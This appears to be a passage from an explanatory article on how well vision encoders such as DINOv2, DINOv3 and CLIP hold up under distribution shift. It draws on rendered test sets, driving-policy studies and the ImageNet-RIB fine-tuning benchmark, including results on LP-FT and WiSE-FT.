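| DINOv2 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 4.8 |
| DINOv3 | 67.1 | 72.9 | 5.1 |
| AIMv2 | 71.6 | 71.3 | 5.1 |

At this size, DINOv3 beats DINOv2 by 9 points on ImageNet-R and 10 on ObjectNet in the DINOv3 paper. On iWildCam, DINOv3 trails by 3 points with the usual features but is slightly ahead with the last activation. Changing where the probe is attached, which ImageNet users hardly think about, is therefore enough to reverse the order. The supervised ViT comes last in every column, so the published scores still help rule out a weak encoder.

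All four encoders are close to useless on RxRx1. Even features taken from the best point in any of the networks give only about 10% accuracy. Guessing would give 0.1%, so the features do contain some information about the cells. A biologist could not have predicted this poor result from the published scores on drawings, blur or odd viewpoints.

The table gives one accuracy per dataset and doesn't separate familiar cameras from new ones, so it doesn't show how much accuracy drops on new cameras.

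### Rendered pictures that change one thing

Switching to photographs from a new hospital or to ObjectNet changes the images in many ways at once. Rendered test sets avoid this. PUG (Photorealistic Unreal Graphics) is a family of such sets made with the Unreal game engine. A program sets up every scene, so it can move the camera without changing the object, material, background or lighting.

Leinberger built the rendered pictures in the Bamberg thesis along the same lines. The Multi-Factor set starts from a base scene for each object, seen from the front with its original material, a plain background, natural light and no fog, and then changes one factor at a time. Each setting has 160 images. The table gives the difference in accuracy between the best and the worst setting of each factor, in points, for two DINO encoders with k-NN heads and a complete ResNet-50 classifier:

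| Factor | DINOv2-L | DINOv3-L | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viewpoint | 25.6 | 23.1 | 16.7 |
| Material | 21.3 | 23.1 | 15.6 |
| Background | 7.5 | 8.8 | 14.4 |
| Lighting | 4.4 | 5.0 | 11.3 |
| Fog | 1.9 | 4.4 | 0.6 |

Viewpoint and material affect accuracy most. DINOv2-L recognised objects 43.8% of the time from the front, but only 18.1% of the time when the same objects were seen from above. Accuracy still fell from 59.7% to 25.5% when any answer from the right broad category counted as correct, such as any kind of bottle for a bottle. Glass was the hardest material for both DINO encoders, and wood made almost no difference to them.

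The smaller numbers are not very reliable. With 160 images, an accuracy of 44% has a 95% interval of almost ±8 points. Comparing the same objects under two settings is more precise, but picking the best and worst of six settings exaggerates the difference. Surprisingly, DINOv3-L got seven more of the 160 images right with fog. Fog could conceivably help by hiding the background, but seven images are too few to conclude that it does.

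ResNet-50 lost five sixths of its correct answers on glass (18.8% to 3.1%), while DINOv2-L lost half. The table also makes ResNet-50 look less sensitive to material than DINOv2-L, because it gives the drops in percentage points (15.6 against 21.3) and a network that starts at 18.8% can't lose more than 18.8 points.

### A texture effect that may be a viewpoint effect

The second rendered set, Multi-Color, repaints the same objects in plain plastic of different colours. Colour made little difference to the large encoders. DINOv2-L's accuracy stayed between 29.7% and 31.8% across all nine colours, compared with 48.1% with the original textures. Leinberger concludes that removing the texture lowered its accuracy by about 17 points.

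The thesis also gives accuracy for each viewpoint separately, and these results contradict the 17-point overall drop in accuracy with plastic. In the Multi-Factor set, DINOv2-L got 43.8% from the front and 18.1% from above with original textures, compared with 45.2% and 16.9% with plastic, averaged over the colours. At the three other viewpoints, the results for original textures and plastic agree to within about a point.

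The 48.1% figure probably comes from front views alone, while the plastic figures average over all five directions, including the difficult view from above. If so, the 17-point difference is mostly an effect of viewpoint. Because the set controls every factor, anyone with the rendered images could check this in a few minutes by scoring both materials on the same views.

### Do the usual test sets predict the rendered ones?

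Leinberger ranked 28 combinations of encoder and k-NN settings on each test set and computed Spearman correlations between the rankings. A correlation of 1 means the order is the same on both sets, and 0 means the orders are unrelated.

| Ranking on | Correlation with Multi-Factor | Correlation with Multi-Color |
|---|---|---|
| PUG's ImageNet set | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.88 | 0.90 |
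| ImageNet-A | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| ObjectNet | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| ImageNet, clean | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.59 | 0.79 |

The harder shifted sets predict how the encoders rank on rendered objects considerably better than clean accuracy does. This differs from what Wenzel and colleagues found, probably because the thesis includes CLIP and DINO encoders, whose shifted scores don't simply follow their clean ones.

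I would still treat the exact values with caution. The 28 combinations are far from independent, since many are the same encoder before and after fine-tuning on ImageNet. Pipeline faults can also make rankings agree. DINOv3-B has implausibly low scores on both ObjectNet and Multi-Color, and if one error caused both, the two rankings would look more alike than they are. The table leaves out ImageNet-C (0.65 and 0.49) because its scores in the thesis are probably faulty.

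Even a perfect rank correlation would not predict how much accuracy drops. In the same thesis, DINOv2-L falls from 81.1% on clean ImageNet to 59.4% on sketches and 38.6% on the rendered objects of the Multi-Factor set. A ResNet-50 fine-tuned on ImageNet falls from 77.5% to 24.2% and 9.2% on the same sets. DINOv2-L therefore loses about 21 points between sketches and rendered objects, while the ResNet loses 15, although the ResNet is less accurate on both.

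### Driving at night, in the city, in the snow

Steering a car requires different information from an encoder's features than naming an object does. In *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number*, Mallak and Maalouf (2026) tested driving policies, which are networks that turn camera images into steering and throttle commands. They ran the tests in VISTA, a simulator built from recorded drives, and described each scene by five factors: rural or urban, season, weather, day or night, and whether the other road users are cars or animals. They trained a policy on one combination, such as a dry rural summer day with cars, and then tested it in scenes that differed from that combination in one, two or three factors.

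Some policies learned from pixels alone. Others received patch features from a frozen DINO, CLIP or BLIP-2 encoder (BLIP-2 is a model that connects images to a language model) and trained only a small transformer on top. These are the average success rates in shifted scenes:

| Policy | Success (%) |
|---|---|
| Convolutional network, no pretrained features | 40.4 |
| Small transformer, no pretrained features | 57.2 |
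| Small transformer on frozen DINO features | 84.0 |
| Small transformer on frozen CLIP features | 86.4 |
| Small transformer on frozen BLIP-2 features | 88.5 |

Frozen features raised success by 27 to 31 points over the same kind of policy without them. Mallak and Maalouf report that when three factors changed at once, policies with frozen features stayed above 85%, while all the others fell below 50%. But frozen features also slowed decisions. The plain transformer needed about 17 milliseconds per decision, DINO made it 2.4 times slower, and the BLIP-2 policy took more than two seconds, which is far too slow for a moving car.

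This is good evidence that pretrained features help on a task very unlike ImageNet classification, but weaker evidence about which encoder to choose. The comparison covers only three encoders, they are within 4.5 points of each other, and BLIP-2's lead is of no practical use at that speed. Someone would have to run a dozen encoders on both those test sets and the driving task to find out whether ImageNet-R or ObjectNet scores predict driving success.

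The study is more informative about the size of drops. Moving from countryside to city or from day to night lowered performance by about 31% each, the largest effects of any single change. Replacing cars with animals lowered it by about 10%, and moderate rain by about 7%. In the Bamberg thesis, near-darkness did not lower the encoders' scores, and DINOv2-L had its best score there. The two studies dim the light in different ways, and driving requires seeing the edge of the road as well as the object in the middle of the picture, so a small lighting effect in an object recognition test is no reason to expect a small one in driving.

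Adding up the effects of single changes doesn't predict their combined effect. Some pairs of changes partly cancelled out, while a change of season combined with a change from day to night was especially harmful. A table with one column per factor doesn't show these interactions, so a user who expects snow at night has to test that combination.

### What fine-tuning does to features

The results so far come from frozen encoders or average over frozen and fine-tuned ones. Many users fine-tune the encoder, training all its weights along with the head. This gives the network more freedom to fit the new data, and Wenzel and colleagues found that it beat training the head alone on most tasks when the whole training set was available. With only ten images per class, training the head alone was better on 40% of the tasks.

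Fine-tuning can also damage features that the new training data doesn't use. A model with a single feature is enough to show how. Let the feature be

z = b₁x₁ + b₂x₂,

where x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0 for a photograph of a goldfish, and x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1 for a drawing of one. Pretraining has set b₁ = b₂ = 1, so both pictures have the same feature. The head multiplies it by v, and the correct score is 1.

1. **Frozen encoder.** Training on photographs changes only v, which ends at 1. The drawing also gets a score of 1, although the head has never seen a drawing.
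2. **Full fine-tuning.** Suppose v starts at 0.2. The photograph's score is too low, so training raises both v and b₁. It never changes b₂, because x₂ is 0 in every photograph.
3. **The result.** With small gradient steps, v² − b₁² stays at its starting value of −0.96. Training stops when v·b₁ = 1, which gives v = 0.79 and b₁ = 1.26. The photograph's score is now exactly right, but the drawing's is only 0.79.

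The encoder no longer treats the two pictures alike. In a real network with many classes, a shortfall like this can give a wrong class the highest score. The poor starting head is the cause. If v had been 1 from the outset, the photograph would have had the right score and nothing would have changed. In 2022, Kumar and colleagues proposed LP-FT, which starts with a fitted head by training a linear probe on the frozen features, and then fine-tunes everything from there.

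### ImageNet-RIB

Hwang, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *ImageNet-RIB Benchmark*, measured how much robustness survives fine-tuning. They used eight shifted sets, namely ImageNet-V2, A, R, Sketch and C, ObjectNet, and two sets that turn ImageNet's validation photographs into cartoons and drawings. They fine-tuned a classifier on one of these sets, tested it on the other seven, and repeated this for all eight. The robustness improvement after training on set i is

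RIᵢ = (1/7) Σⱼ [accuracy on set j after training − accuracy on set j before],

where j runs over the other seven sets. The mean over all eight choices of i is the mRI. A negative mRI means that training on one kind of unfamiliar picture made the network worse on the rest.

One case shows what the average contains. These are accuracies in percent for a ViT-B/16 that had learned from ImageNet-1k alone, before and after further training on ImageNet-R:

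| Method | Clean ImageNet | V2 | Sketch | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| before | 79.2 | 66.4 | 28.0 | 56.0 |
| linear probe | 78.7 | 66.6 | 30.2 | 56.2 |
| full fine-tuning | 69.8 | 59.2 | 46.7 | 52.0 |
| LP-FT | 74.7 | 63.4 | 46.9 | 55.3 |
| WiSE-FT | 79.1 | 67.1 | 44.7 | 59.6 |

Full fine-tuning on art and cartoons made the network much better at sketches and much worse at photographs. The gain on sketches is somewhat overstated, since ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch share images. LP-FT kept the gain and halved the decline on clean photographs, as one would expect from the one-feature model. WiSE-FT, which averages the weights from before and after fine-tuning, did better still, keeping most of the gain on sketches with almost no decline elsewhere.

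Clean accuracy is an unreliable guide in this benchmark. Training the same network on ImageNet-C raised its clean accuracy to 99.8%, because ImageNet-C is made from the validation photographs, but its accuracy on ImageNet-V2 fell by 5.3 points.

### When the best encoder becomes the worst

The most striking result concerns the networks that start out best. Hwang and colleagues compared ViT-B/16 networks with different pretraining, all of which had also trained on ImageNet-1k before the experiment. The first column below is the rough average of their published accuracies on the eight sets:

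| Pretraining | Average before (%) | mRI, full fine-tuning | mRI, linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1k | 42 | +1.3 | +0.7 |
| ImageNet-21k | 49 | −0.1 | +0.4 |
| ImageNet-21k, stronger augmentation | 57 | −5.5 | −0.3 |
| OpenAI's 400 million captioned images | 61 | −38.0 | −2.0 |
| LAION, 2 billion captioned images | 60 | −38.1 | −2.0 |

The LAION network leads the ImageNet-1k network by about 18 points before fine-tuning and trails it by about 21 afterwards. LP-FT hardly helped, with an mRI of −37.1 for the LAION network, so a bad starting head can't be the main cause of the drop. WiSE-FT reduced the loss to 21.6 points, which is still very large.

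Hwang and colleagues ruled out some simple explanations. Fine-tuning on ImageNet's ordinary validation photographs caused a similar collapse, so the style of the new pictures isn't to blame. The caption-trained networks also didn't fit the new data unusually fast. But when the researchers fine-tuned a LAION model on parts of ImageNet's training set, accuracy fell sharply with few images per class and much less with more. Changing the learning rate or the number of epochs did not remove the effect.

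The size of the pretraining set seems to matter too. CLIP ResNet-50 networks had an mRI of −2.6 after pretraining on 15 million images and −7.1 after 12 million, but −24.1 after OpenAI's 400 million. Hwang and colleagues do not determine the cause. Their main comparison contains no DINO encoder, so it is unknown whether DINOv3, which learned from even more images than OpenAI's CLIP but without captions, would have a higher mRI.

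These experiments are harsh because ImageNet-V2 has only ten images per class, and few people would retrain every weight of a large encoder on so little data. Results can be quite different with a large training set. In the Bamberg thesis, a CLIP-B encoder with a k-NN head classified 8.6% of the Multi-Factor pictures correctly, and a version fine-tuned on ImageNet classified 25.7% correctly.

The published ranking is a fair starting point for someone who will keep the encoder frozen. Fitting a new head changed the average in the table above by at most two points, although it lowered the score of an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 by as much as 11.2. For someone who will fine-tune, a frozen score describes only the starting network. It doesn't predict the size of the drop after fine-tuning, and with a small training set it may not predict which encoder will do best. The remedy is to test on the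 shifted sets again after fine-tuning, and to include a model that averages the old and new weights, which needs no further training.
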